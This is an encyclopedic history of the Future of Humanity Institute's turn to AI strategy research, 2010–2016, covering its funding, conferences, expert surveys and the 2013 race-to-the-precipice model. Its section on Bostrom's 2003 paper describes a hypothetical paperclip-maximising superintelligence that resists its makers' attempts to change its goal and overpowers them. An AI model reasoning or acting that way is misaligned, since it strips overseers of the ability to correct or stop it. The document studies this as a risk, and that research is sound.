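# The Future of Humanity Institute's turn to AI strategy research, 2010–2016

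## The institute before 2010

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied large questions about humanity's future, above all the threats to its survival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. For its first five years its staff worked mostly on the ethics of enhancing human abilities and treated artificial intelligence (AI) as one danger among many. Between 2010 and 2016 AI became their main subject. Some worked on technical AI safety, research on building AI systems that do what people intend and stay under human control. Others studied how people, companies and governments should act so that the arrival of advanced AI goes well, which came to be known as AI strategy. Neither was an established academic subject when FHI opened.

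The fullest history of the institute is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), written by one of its first employees. Sandberg called it an epitaph and warned that it would be neither unbiased nor complete.

### Money, staff and a home in Oxford

James Martin was an IT entrepreneur who had turned to writing about the future. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history, according to the journalist Tom Ough. Ough (2025) writes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that Bostrom, then a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, heard of Martin's plans from another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, and made his case to the university's development office. FHI staff used to tell a story in which Bostrom won Martin over at a dinner for donors, but Bostrom remembers no single turning point.

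A small part of the gift paid for a few people for three years. Extensions followed, and by Sandberg's figures Martin's money came to £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year. The money reached FHI through the James Martin 21st Century School (later the Oxford Martin School), which linked institutes across the university's faculties. FHI's job within the school was to look for long-term, overarching issues, while the other institutes took more specific ones. The school's director, Ian Goldin, also wanted research that could change something outside the university, and the school paid for policy outreach when it could.

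FHI was administratively part of the Faculty of Philosophy. It shared a plain office building, Littlegate House, with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which was interested in the same questions. Besides the director, it had only three salaried researchers. Sandberg, who had a doctorate in computational neuroscience, arrived in January 2006. Bostrom told Ough that he looked for "brainpower especially", and for a willingness to work in areas that had no clear method yet. In FHI's first progress report, of April 2006, he called the research agenda "opportunistic", meaning that the staff would take up questions that they could analyse and where new insight would most help humanity navigate its future.

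### Enhancement and brain emulation

FHI's first large project was ENHANCE, a study of the ethics and social effects of human enhancement that the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. It had little to do with extinction. The Oxford group took the part on cognitive enhancement, meaning drugs and other techniques for improving memory, attention or reasoning. FHI's staff produced the reports that the grant required and spent the rest of their time on the questions they cared about more. The project and its offshoots led to several widely cited papers, including one by Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord on removing status quo bias from judgements about enhancement.

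Work on whole brain emulation brought the institute closer to the subject of machine intelligence. Emulation means copying the functional structure of a brain into software by an automated process, so that the software does what the brain did. In May 2007 FHI held a two-day workshop on the subject, and in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap of the technical advances that emulation would need. A research community grew out of the roadmap, though Sandberg concedes it has remained small and specialised.

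By then the staff's interests had settled on technologies that could change the human condition, risks to humanity's future, and methods for thinking about such uncertain subjects. From November 2006 they also ran *Overcoming Bias*, a public blog on rationality and the future. LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, later grew out of it.

### Existential risk and the case for worrying about AI

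The concept of existential risk, which came to organise FHI's work, was older than the institute. Bostrom, then at Yale, defined it in *Existential Risks* (2002) as a risk where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each one), and reserved the term for risks that are both global and terminal. A world war with conventional weapons would be horrible, but it does not count as existential because humanity could eventually recover. A permanent loss of most of humanity's potential would count even if nobody died.

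Global catastrophic risk is a wider term than existential risk and covers any risk of serious worldwide harm, whether or not it threatens human survival. Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković edited a 2008 book titled *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Baum (2009), reviewing it in *Risk Analysis*, reports their threshold as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. A bad influenza pandemic would meet that threshold without coming close to ending the species. In a later transcribed talk on existential risk and AI, Bostrom presented existential risks as the most extreme global catastrophic risks.

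In the 2002 paper Bostrom listed sudden disasters that could wipe out intelligent life, in rough order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in third. "Badly programmed superintelligence" was fourth, ahead of engineered viruses. He offered the order only as a starting point for discussion.

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains of interest. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) explained why one could be dangerous even if nobody meant any harm. Its designers choose its goals, and intelligence alone does not make those goals humane. Suppose a well-meaning team mistakenly builds a system whose top goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. Changing that goal would result in fewer paperclips,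 so the system has a reason to resist if its makers try. It also plans better than they do and can develop technologies they lack, so they may be unable to stop it. If they fail, it turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories.

Bostrom qualified this argument in two places. He wrote that a system will keep its goal if it has a definite and clearly identified top goal, which human beings may not have. He also called it only plausible that the first superintelligence would be too powerful for anyone to oppose. A reader who rejects either point has much less reason to fear the paperclip machine.

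In 2003, Bostrom concluded that the overall risk was lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", which may surprise readers who know only his later work. He reasoned that if superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to take that risk in any case. If it comes before advanced nanotechnology, it can help remove the dangers of nanotechnology, but if nanotechnology comes first, humanity must survive both in turn. His argument was already about strategy, since it concerned the order in which technologies should arrive, but he did not discuss what developers should do if speed and care conflicted.

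### The 2008 conference and book

In July 2008 FHI held a four-day conference on these risks at Oxford's Saïd Business School, where it also launched the book. It advertised the event as a way to advance knowledge and "increase academic interest in this neglected area". AI was a small part of the conference. The event notice, the Oxford Martin School's *Conference* (2008), lists nuclear terrorism, comets and asteroids, pandemics, nanotechnology and the loss of biodiversity among the topics. FHI's provisional programme includes a talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who worked outside the universities, on "Rationally Considering the End of the World". The book was similarly broad. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), 25 experts covered natural catastrophes, nuclear war, terrorism, global warming, biological weapons, totalitarianism, nanotechnology,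 general AI and social collapse.

During the conference the organisers handed out an informal survey. They asked participants for their best guess at the chance of several kinds of disaster before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported these median answers:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
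| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

The median estimate of the total risk of extinction before 2100 was 19%. Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results with a grain of salt. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and people who attend a conference on catastrophe are hardly a neutral sample, so the table is worth little as a forecast.

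The survey does, however, show how much the choice of definition mattered. AI ranks seventh of the eight causes by the chance of a million deaths but ties for first by the chance of extinction, because the median respondent gave the same 5% chance to AI killing a billion people as to it killing everyone. By these estimates, AI is one of the less pressing subjects for someone who studies global catastrophes in general but among the most pressing for someone who studies existential risk, and FHI's staff increasingly thought in terms of existential risk.

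Participants also made proposals to policymakers. Many of those on nuclear weapons and biotechnology were concrete, such as cutting the number of warheads, reducing stocks of highly enriched uranium, and creating a global body for catastrophic risk modelled on the UN's climate panel. Participants disagreed about AI, nanotechnology and cognitive enhancement. Some wanted governments to avoid funding these technologies, and others wanted crash programmes so that the right people would have them first.

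FHI's audience already included officials and policy specialists. On 21 July, the day after the conference, FHI and another Oxford body, the Policy Foresight Programme, held a workshop on what governments could do. The workshop report, FHI's *Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), discusses an international process for assessing the dangers of new biotechnologies and identifying regulations to reduce them.

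### Papers, grants and the making of a field

Conferences of this kind were a small part of the staff's work. FHI was short of money, and its members felt that they had to write papers that were "academically legible", in Sandberg's phrase, which other scholars would recognise as proper work in a known discipline. The same pressure shaped hiring, because outside faculty sat on the appointment panels and had to understand candidates' work. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute counted 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books. That is a large output for a director and three researchers in twenty months, and the tally probably includes work by associates and papers begun earlier.

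Some of this output served the grants more than the institute's purpose. In a LessWrong comment that Sandberg quotes, someone at FHI explained that without unrestricted money the staff had to chase academic funds, each of which obliged them to do work less relevant to the problems they thought important. The scattered results might then put off private donors, which would leave FHI still more dependent on academic funds. It is hard to tell how large the effect was. Sandberg's breakdown of FHI's income from 2005 to 2016 attributes 60% to the Martin School, 20% to the insurer Amlin and 20% to private donors, but omits the European money behind ENHANCE.

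Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, later described the underlying conflict to Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. The philosophy faculty's currency, he said, was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". In its early years FHI had to publish the kind of papers the faculty valued. Those peer-reviewed papers and an Oxford address also made odd subjects easier for other academics to take seriously.

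Sandberg's name for the larger purpose is field-building, and he describes it in five steps:

1. Convince other practitioners that a new topic is worth studying.
2. Demonstrate that researchers can make progress on it.
3. Develop research agendas.
4. Establish organisations.
5. If all goes well, help to direct funding and interest to the field.

He set out these steps in 2024, knowing how things had turned out, so they are weak evidence of a plan made in 2005. They still help show how far each subject had come by 2010. Brain emulation had a workshop and a roadmap, which amounts to a research agenda. Global catastrophic risk had a conference, a book from a university press and the beginnings of a scholarly community. AI had Bostrom's early papers and a share of other people's programmes. FHI held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011, and hired its first technical AI safety researchers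 in 2011 and 2012.

People who feared advanced AI could instead have campaigned for specific laws or bans. The answers from 2008 suggest that such a campaign would have had trouble settling on a demand, because even the people most worried about these risks disagreed about whether governments should cut support for AI research or speed it up. That is a reason to do the research first. But academic and political work were never fully separate at FHI, whose main funder expected its work to reach policymakers.

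Most of the evidence for what the academic route achieved comes from people who took it. Sandberg worked at FHI for eighteen years. Ough is an outsider, but he relied heavily on interviews with former staff, and the university answered his detailed questions only with a statement it had already released. Their accounts can establish what FHI's staff did and when, but are a poor guide to what would have happened without that work. The record of the following years, when AI became the institute's main subject, allows a better test of whether working as academics built a field that a campaign for laws could not have built.

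## Conferences and expert surveys, 2011–2013

By 2010 FHI's work on cognitive enhancement was ending. Scholars and the public were still interested in the subject, but Sandberg recalls that the staff had concluded enhancement would probably matter little over the coming years compared with global catastrophic risks and AI. He continued some research in neuroethics while the institute moved on to other subjects.

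Bostrom's own writing also turned toward AI. In 2009 he started a book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI soon grew too large for it, because the dangers of superintelligent systems, especially ones able to improve themselves, raised far more questions than he had expected. The chapter became a research project, which a study group at the institute discussed as he wrote. He published it in 2014 as a separate book, *Superintelligence*, which argues that people need to learn how to control such a system before anyone builds one.

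### The Winter Intelligence Conference, January 2011

Sandberg dates the start of FHI's pivot to the Winter Intelligence Conference of 14–17 January 2011, its first conference explicitly about AI. According to the programme, only about half of the conference was about AI. Friday was devoted to a symposium on *The Unity of Consciousness*, a book by the philosopher Tim Bayne. On Saturday, speakers discussed kinds of intelligence that debates about IQ leave out, such as group intelligence and the role of the emotions. One of them, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, spoke about a universal theory of AI.

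The Sunday was devoted to machine intelligence. Matthew Blaschko of Oxford and Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan described the state of the art in machine perception and learning. Moshe Looks of Google talked about statistical models. According to the conference report, part of which is preserved on the LessWrong page *Videos from FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference*, he suggested that the huge data sets the internet was producing might lead to forms of statistical "intelligence" very unlike the traditional idea of AI. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist at University College London who had just co-founded DeepMind, spoke on combining neuroscience with machine learning to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at roughly the human level. FHI's researchers later collaborated with DeepMind. Bostrom spoke on the control problem, or how people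 could keep control of a machine more intelligent than they are, and Yudkowsky closed the day with "Friendly AI: Why It's Not That Simple".

On the Monday, participants in a workshop at the Ashmolean Museum spent a full day discussing the argument in Bostrom's manuscript, more than three years before the book appeared. They had to read about 125 pages in advance. The four sessions, titled "Leadup", "Powers", "Dynamics" and "Default Outcomes", covered the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines at a growing pace. AI had been only one of many catastrophes discussed at the 2008 conference.

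### The poll of the 2011 participants

FHI also polled the audience during the Sunday session. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 completed forms, a response rate of about 41%. The survey defined human-level machine intelligence as a system that can substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Participants gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it would be developed, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress.

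The median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150. The middle half of the answers for the 50% date ran from 2040 to 2080, and one person wrote 3050. Two respondents implied that such a machine would never exist, and three others put the chance that one ever would between 50% and 90%.

Participants also divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe". Sandberg and Bostrom described the answers without giving percentages. Probability was concentrated at both ends of the scale, and many individuals thought both extremes likely, so the audience had not split into optimists and pessimists. People who gave later dates tended to expect neutral consequences.

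Survey participants also estimated the chance that IBM's computer Watson would beat the human champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February. The median estimate was 64.5%, and Watson won. A single event is very little evidence of forecasting skill, but the estimate was notably cautious for an audience that took human-level machines seriously.

In April 2011 Sandberg announced the results on his blog under the title *When will we get our robot overlords?* He and Bostrom had been more guarded in the report. They called the survey an informal poll of self-selected participants, noted that some had come in groups whose members probably shared views, and advised readers to take the results with "a large grain of salt".

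### AGI-12 and the philosophers of AI

FHI held its second Winter Intelligence Conference in December 2012. This time it hosted AGI-12, that year's meeting of a small group of researchers trying to build general AI directly, and followed it with its own conference on the impacts and risks of AGI. Only 7 of the 111 participants came just for the second event, so nearly everyone who heard the talks on risk had come to Oxford for the conference on building AGI. According to a LessWrong post, *2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available*, the speakers included Stuart Armstrong of FHI on the poor record of AI predictions, Miles Brundage on the limits of machine ethics, and Carl Shulman on whether people could use untrustworthy brain emulations to make trustworthy ones. An AI journal published the papers from the impacts conference as a special issue in 2014.

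This work helped build the field, but it reached a narrow audience. Most AI researchers in 2012 worked on specific engineering problems and treated general AI as a distant ideal at best. The people at AGI-12 already believed in general AI, so FHI only had to convince them that it could be dangerous.

The Oxford conference of September 2013, which FHI hosted, drew a wider range of participants. It was the second conference on the Philosophy and Theory of AI. Its organiser, the philosopher Vincent Müller, had held the first in Thessaloniki in 2011, where Hubert Dreyfus, for decades the best-known philosophical critic of AI, gave a keynote. In Oxford, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the keynote, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett also took part. Russell's presence mattered because FHI had barely reached mainstream AI researchers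 until then.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey of four groups

In November 2012 Müller and Bostrom began a larger survey, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They sent an online questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups: participants in the 2011 Thessaloniki conference, participants in the December 2012 Oxford conferences, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI according to a Microsoft database. They finished drawing up the groups in May 2013.

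They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" for a system that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", because terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" would have tied the questionnaire to particular camps. This definition is less demanding than the 2011 one, since a machine could meet it without doing original science. They asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a system existing, assuming that scientific activity continued without major disruption. They then asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years of such a system existing. The last main question was about the long-run effect on humanity and used the same five outcomes as the 2011 poll.

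| Group | Answers | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years | Chance of a bad outcome (of which extremely bad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thessaloniki conference, 2011 | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 35% (18%) |
| Oxford AGI conferences, 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 36% (24%) |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 19% (6%) |
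| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 21% (8%) |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% | 31% (18%) |

The dates and the chances of superintelligence are medians, and the outcome figures are averages. For both later questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, so the 31% is the chance of harm if it arrives. Some doubted that it would, and 28 people chose "never" when asked for the 90% date. Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the averages, which makes the dates look earlier.

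The respondents also picked the research approaches that might contribute most. Cognitive science came first with 48%. Artificial neural networks, the basis of the leading systems of the 2020s, came fourth with 40%.

Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts expected superintelligence within a few decades and thought it "quite possibly bad for humanity". They argued that this was reason enough to study its effects "before it is too late", but they made no demands on governments.

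They added a more modest argument that does not depend on the survey results. They knew of no compelling reason to think that progress in AI would stop, or that superintelligent systems would be good for humanity.

### What these samples can show

The combined figures depend heavily on who answered. The 72 people from the AGI conferences formed the largest group, had the highest response rate and gave the earliest 50% date, which is also the date for the whole sample. The other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. The computer scientist Toby Walsh pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts.

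The outcome figures show the same pattern. The two groups who had attended conferences organised by Müller, alone or with Bostrom, made up 115 of the 170 respondents and put the chance of a bad outcome at about 35%. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors put it at about 20%. That is still a striking estimate from people with no particular tie to FHI, and it is a better guide to opinion among AI researchers than the overall figure of 31%.

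The survey of the 100 most-cited authors has its own weakness, because 71 of them did not reply. If all 71 had put the chance of a bad outcome at zero, the group's average would have fallen from 21% to about 6%. Some recipients certainly declined out of disagreement. Dreyfus allowed Müller and Bostrom to print his refusal, in which he called the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". The questions avoided the usual slogans, but the invitation may have encouraged that reaction by announcing that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*.

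Müller and Bostrom tried to test for this bias by writing personally to 28 people who had not replied, 11 from Thessaloniki and 17 of the most-cited authors, urging them to answer. Three did, two of them from the most-cited group. Those two gave earlier dates than their group, while the Thessaloniki participant's 50% date was 55 years later than the Thessaloniki median. Müller and Bostrom reported no evidence that non-respondents expected later dates, but with only three replies the test could hardly have found any.

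Older polls show how much the audience matters. In 2006, at a conference marking fifty years of AI research, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 50 said it would take more than fifty years and another 50 said never. Three years later, 21 participants at an AGI conference gave a median of 2040 for a machine that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Both the audience and the wording of the question differed between the two polls. Answers still vary by audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median member of an audience at Harvard put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at around 50% before the event. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a nearly identical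 question in 2023.

A self-selected sample can therefore show that some people hold a view, and comparing groups who answered the same questions can suggest which group holds it more strongly, but neither can show what share of a profession holds it. The weaker finding was still useful to FHI in 2013. Some of the most-cited people in AI had said anonymously that there was a real chance of catastrophe, which made the subject harder to dismiss as science fiction.

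Sandberg credits FHI with pioneering the systematic survey of experts on AI. This is truer of FHI's method than of the idea of polling experts, which was older. In 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question on an eventual "takeover" by machines thought the risk negligible, and most of the rest thought it substantial. FHI added a set of questions that others could repeat. Sandberg lists among its surveys the 2016 study that began a series by the research project AI Impacts.

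The newest survey in that series appeared in September 2026, with answers from December 2024. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, received replies from about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 10%, twice the 2023 figure.

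The 2042 date is close to Müller and Bostrom's 2040, but it is for a much harder target than theirs, which was doing most professions as well as a typical person. Wording still changes the answers a great deal. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. Its sample is also partly self-selected, because most of the people it invited did not reply, but it chose them from publication records rather than the guest lists of conferences on the future of AI. The surveys of 2011 to 2013 are best read as a record of what a few hundred interested people thought just before machine learning took off.

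### Money and staff

From 2011 FHI also had money for longer-term work of this kind. The Oxford Martin School set up a Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which provided £1.2 million for 2012–2014. This was about £400,000 a year, twice what Martin's money had provided annually before. A private donor added £225,000. Müller joined FHI because of the programme, and he and Bostrom promised in their questionnaire that the results would appear on the programme's website.

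The programme's stated task was to analyse long-range technological change and the social effects of "future transformative technologies", including AI. In its best-known work, which was unrelated to superintelligence, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne devised a way to estimate which occupations machines could take over. This led to the widely cited claim that 47% of jobs may be at risk, which Sandberg considers widely misunderstood.

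FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as researchers in technical AI safety. Armstrong had already written a 2010 report for the institute on "utility indifference", which explored how designers might give a system no reason to cause or prevent a particular event. The idea is directly relevant to Bostrom's paperclip machine, which had a reason to resist any change to its goal. The new researchers' job was to look for solutions to problems that Bostrom had until then mostly described.

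### The rest of the institute's work

The institute still worked on many subjects besides AI. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* lists six technical reports from 2010 to 2013, and three of them concern AI: Armstrong's report on indifference, the 2011 survey, and a mathematical model of a race between AI teams. The others deal with how a civilisation could survive indefinitely by making backup copies, how to reason about one's own existence as evidence, and what happens when any member of a group can act alone. Armstrong wrote or co-wrote five of the six. In 2013 he and Sandberg also published a paper on how intelligent life might spread between galaxies. Eric Drexler, who had founded the study of molecular nanotechnology, joined in 2011 and published a book on atomically precise manufacturing in 2013.

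The largest distraction was a project for the reinsurance company Amlin, which paid FHI £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016. Much of the insurance industry estimates its losses from storms and earthquakes with the same few complex and imperfect models. Amlin asked FHI whether this shared dependence could make many firms fail together, as banks had in the crisis of 2007–2008. The researchers studied cognitive biases and how people in the industry come to trust a model, and in 2015 they produced a scoring system for the risk.

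A January 2014 photograph of the insurance project's team shows seven people, including Bostrom, Sandberg, Armstrong and Müller, so the project took time from some of the people working on AI. Sandberg found the insurance work useful and indirectly linked to FHI's interests, but "not a natural fit". Another Oxford institute later took it over.

FHI's public descriptions of itself did not change with its research. In October 2010 it promised on its website to bring "careful thinking to bear on big-picture questions about humanity and its prospects". A year later, after Armstrong had been appointed and the new programme had begun, it described itself there as the leading centre for such questions. At a strategy meeting in 2011, the staff agreed that FHI was "primarily about improving the future of humanity". The versions of 2016, 2017 and 2020 are equally general, and none of them mentions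 AI.

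## The 2013 model of a race between AI teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an eight-page FHI technical report, took up a question that Bostrom had left open in 2003: what happens when speed and care conflict. If several AI teams want to be first, one may cut its precautions to get ahead, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. This is called a race dynamic. Sandberg recalls that FHI noticed the danger early, and the 2013 report turned it into a mathematical model.

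The report is the clearest early example of AI strategy done as academic research. It uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to model how rival developers behave, whatever kind of AI they build. Economists and political scientists already knew the method, so they could check the results and change the assumptions even if they had never heard of FHI. According to MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, Shulman contributed while he was a research fellow there. The journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), has a more cautious abstract, in which the lessons for safe development depend on whether the results hold in more realistic models.

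### How the model works

The model has five quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of teams | 2 or more |
| c | A team's capability, or skill at building AI | 0 to µ |
| µ | The highest possible capability, which sets how much skill counts against risk-taking | Above 0 |
| s | The safety level a team chooses | 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| e | Enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success | 0 to 1 |

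Each team first receives a random capability c, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s once. Its score is c − s, so taking more precautions lowers it. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that affects everyone.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. When e is 0, teams do not care who wins, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

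A team that drops all its precautions gains one point, which seldom makes up for a lack of skill when µ is 10. When µ is 0.1, skill hardly matters and the most reckless team wins.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They suggested that real teams might reach it gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others.

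### The simplest case, with numbers

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what money and talent they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would succeed. Since the teams all have the same information, they choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

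Suppose that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- The gain: its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing to a rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected gain is ε × se/µ.
- The loss: the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

Teams keep cutting as long as the gain exceeds the loss. They stop when se/µ = 1/n, which gives

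s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least as large as en, no team gains by cutting safety, so every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, the formula gives s = 1/2, so half of all races end in disaster. Teams that start at complete safety have a reason to move toward that level. At first, each wins half the time and its AI always works, so each expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time and its AI works in 90% of those cases. Its expected payoff rises to about 0.54 and its rival's falls to about 0.41, which gives the rival a reason to cut safety too.

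Both teams stop cutting safety at 0.5, where each expects a payoff of 0.25. A team that cut further, to 0.4, would win more often but expect only 0.24, because its AI would be more likely to fail. A team that returned to complete safety alone would win one race in eight and expect 0.125. Neither team gains by changing its safety level alone, although each would expect twice as much if both had stayed at complete safety.

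### What changes the risk

Armstrong and colleagues solved two further cases. With private information, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', and chooses safety s = c/(en − e + 1), capped at 1 (complete safety). With public information, every team knows every capability. The strongest team always wins, and its safety is Δ/e, also capped at 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second-strongest team.

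Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Risk falls when skill counts for more (a higher µ) and when enmity (e) is lower, whatever the teams know. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when µ is high and each team knows only its own skill. Only weak teams then take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster in this case is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

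Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. A team that learns it is weak realizes that it will probably lose unless it takes more risk. In the first row of the table, a team with private information, which knows only its own capability, sets its safety level at half that capability. The strongest possible team therefore chooses 0.5, the level every team chooses without any information, and all weaker teams choose less.

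With public information, by contrast, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is 0.1 ahead and enmity is 1. If the leader kept its safety at 0.5, the second team could set its own just under 0.4, win, and expect a payoff of nearly 0.4 instead of nothing. To prevent that, the leader must lower its safety to 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. A leader who is 0.8 ahead can keep its safety at 0.8. The average lead between two teams is only a third of µ, however, so on average the harm from close races outweighs the benefit of uneven ones.

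Bostrom had already coined the term "information hazard" for harm that can come from spreading true information, and the report presents this result as an example. The ranking of private and public information is less firm, since public information is safer in the third row. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams share what they know when enmity and µ are low and keep it secret otherwise, though they added that secrecy can hinder trust.

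### Could the teams make a deal?

The teams in the model move once, cannot talk to each other and cannot stay out of the race. They differ in skill but have the same level of enmity and the same view of how bad a disaster would be. No government sets rules for them. Armstrong and colleagues mentioned several refinements, including different levels of enmity and a race that unfolds over time, but argued that the simple version was enough to gain useful insights.

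Toby Ord, their colleague at FHI, questioned whether rational teams would end up in such a race. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, a progress report on a grant to Bostrom, records that Ord had presented an early paper on arms races in AI, which suggested strong incentives to avoid "races to the precipice" if all the players are rational. He seems never to have published it. The bibliographic record for Ord's *AI races*, probably the same work, includes a summary written by an AI system, whose details may be unreliable. According to that summary, teams can do better than an equilibrium with very little safety by drawing lots to decide who drops out, or by enforcing an agreement on one part of the work, such as publishing safety research.

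In the two-team example, if the teams toss a coin and the loser withdraws, the winner has no rival and can build its AI in complete safety. Each team's expected payoff before the toss is 0.5, twice what it gets from racing. After the toss, though, the loser's expected payoff is zero, so it would gain by secretly starting again. Ord's bargain therefore works only if the teams can detect and punish a breach. Armstrong and colleagues also thought that agreements could move teams away from the equilibrium, but they did not model how such agreements would be enforced.

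Researchers still disagree about whether such a deal can hold. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats competition between two economies as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In the model, each side's security is its own AI capability minus its rival's, weighted by a rivalry coefficient. Safety slows capability, so both sides reduce safety to the lowest workable level. But the formula has no term for disaster, so neither side in the model weighs the main reason for restraint.

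*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), another two-country model, does include disaster in the calculation, along with the size of the winner's advantage and uncertainty about who will win. In this model, self-interest can lead both countries to prefer a moratorium. The winner's advantage plays the same role as enmity in the 2013 model, since a country that loses a safe race gets 1 minus that advantage. The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about what each side cares about, which the mathematics cannot settle.

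### Luck and secrecy

In the 2013 model a team that is ahead by the smallest margin wins for certain. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, kept the same payoffs for two competing states but made victory a matter of probability. A state with performance k, meaning capability minus safety, beats a rival with performance k′ with probability

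e^(mk) / (e^(mk) + e^(mk′)),

where the e in this formula is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. The number m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the formula turns back into the 2013 model. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

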